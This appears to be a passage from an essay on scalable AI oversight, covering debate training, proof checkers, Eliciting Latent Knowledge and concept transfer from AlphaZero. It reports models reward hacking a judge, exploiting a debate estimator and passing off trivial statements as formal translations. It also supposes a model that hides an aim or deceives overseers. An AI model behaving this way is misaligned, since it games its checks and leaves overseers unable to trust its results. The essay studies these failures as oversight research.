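Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a Llama model with one billion weights, one as prover and one as estimator, to debate questions about long texts. Larger models stood in for the human judge. The trained models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into saying nothing useful, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradual adjustment of the weights can learn, and they don't think a larger model alone would solve it. But their estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training, so the model's small size may explain much of the failure.

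Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes models that Google DeepMind trained on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. When one model trained alone to raise the judge's scores, those scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked early and then fell. When two models argued against each other, scores and accuracy rose together.

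*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser arguing for an answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped when the judge was weaker than the debaters but still above a certain level of ability, as when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. These gaps between judge and debaters are much narrower than the gap between a person and a model that knows far more. All the tasks also have known answers, which lets researchers measure success but makes the tasks unlike the questions for which overseers most need help.

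### A counterexample that anyone can check

Long mathematical proofs are badly suited to prover-estimator debate because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and using debate for vaguer ones. A proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so small doubts about each step don't add up, even over a million steps.

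The strongest argument that overseers don't need their task breakdown to match the model's computation is that if a result comes with a reliable test, it doesn't matter how the model found it. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn several complex numbers into equally many new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone by another map of the same kind, so no two points end up in the same place.

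Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third output is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it also gives 0. The other two outputs are also the same for both points, so the function has no inverse.

The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample can be checked extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, and the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Others published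 checks in Lean the same day.

The human breakdown came afterwards. Tao splits the problem into three goals. The map must never merge neighbouring points, it must merge some distant ones, and its inputs must form an ordinary three-dimensional space. He builds the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so three inputs give the same product. Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason why the third goal works out. People could know that the conjecture was false without this explanation, and it doesn't show that Fable reasoned the same way.

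Software can be checked in a similar way. Once someone has written down a property, such as never crashing with a memory error, a model can try to prove that a program has it, and a proof checker can verify the proof. An overseer who trusts the proof checker then doesn't have to trust the model's claim that the program has that property.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. A messaging program could be proven memory-safe and still send private messages to the wrong person.

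The overseer still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people wanted. This is harder when a model writes both the statement and the proof, as with the small models that learned to pass off trivial statements as Lean translations of theorems.

Overseers can also infer little about a system's goals from a correct result. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, and a model with a hidden aim could choose one with a weakness that the specification doesn't cover. A model would have far more opportunity to do this in a program that controls a power station than in the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which leaves almost none because the claim is self-contained and nobody has to run it.

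For many tasks, nobody can write a test that checks the answer. A proof checker can't determine whether a hiring policy is fair, whether a patient would accept a treatment's side effects, or whether a plan for the next thirty years is wise. An overseer could instead have the model predict what would happen and judge that outcome, but this works only if the model's answers reflect the information it has.

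### Concepts with no simple translation

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people choose plans by looking at the predicted video. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally, since it needs to predict what the thief does, but people would see nothing wrong in the predicted video.

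Suppose the developers train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can mark its answers only in cases they understand themselves. In those cases, a reporter that translates the system's internal information would answer correctly, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ when the video fools people, which is when the overseer needs the reporter. The training data leaves out those cases, so the developers can't use it to tell which kind of reporter they have trained.

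The ontology problem makes the bad reporter more likely. An ontology here is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. If the system has an internal value for "the diamond is in the room", reading it out may be simple, and training may find that solution. But the system might have no such value and instead predict the video using thousands of quantities that correspond to nothing people have named. Translating these into statements about diamonds could be more complicated than imitating a human viewer, so training that prefers simple solutions would tend to produce a reporter that imitates the viewer.

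Llama's use of 14 for six months after August is a mild case, because a short rule turns 14 into February. The report's concern was cases where no short rule exists. Splitting the question doesn't avoid the difficulty, because an imitator can also answer "Did anyone open the door?" and "Has anything covered the camera?" from the human point of view.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they describe what could go wrong without estimating how often it does. Researchers have found representations of countries, sums and rhymes inside language models, which suggests that human and model ontologies often overlap, though overlap is probably most common for everyday concepts like these.

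### Teaching people the model's concepts

If the model's concepts don't fit into human terms, people can try to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and others tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal state that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games to discard concepts that people already had, and kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero using example positions.

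They then worked with four leading grandmasters. Each player tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The researchers gave the players only positions and moves, with no verbal definitions, so the players had to work out the concepts themselves.

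Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice. The researchers had also filtered out concepts they couldn't teach to a weaker program, so the result is weak evidence about the concepts that are hardest to teach. Still, it suggests that people can learn to check more than they can now. A grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas can recognise a good move that would once have looked like a mistake.

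Using this approach for oversight would be slow and require expertise. Chess also has a reliable way to test whether a strange new idea is good, which most decisions lack. Without such a test, a person who learns a model's concepts may also learn its errors.

The evidence favours the step-checking view for results with a reliable and complete test, such as a counterexample or a proof of the right statement. Splitting a long informal argument into small steps is not enough on its own, and the best protocol so far works only under conditions that many arguments don't meet. For questions about a model's aims or knowledge, the internals view has the stronger case, because a system with a hidden aim can still give a correct answer.
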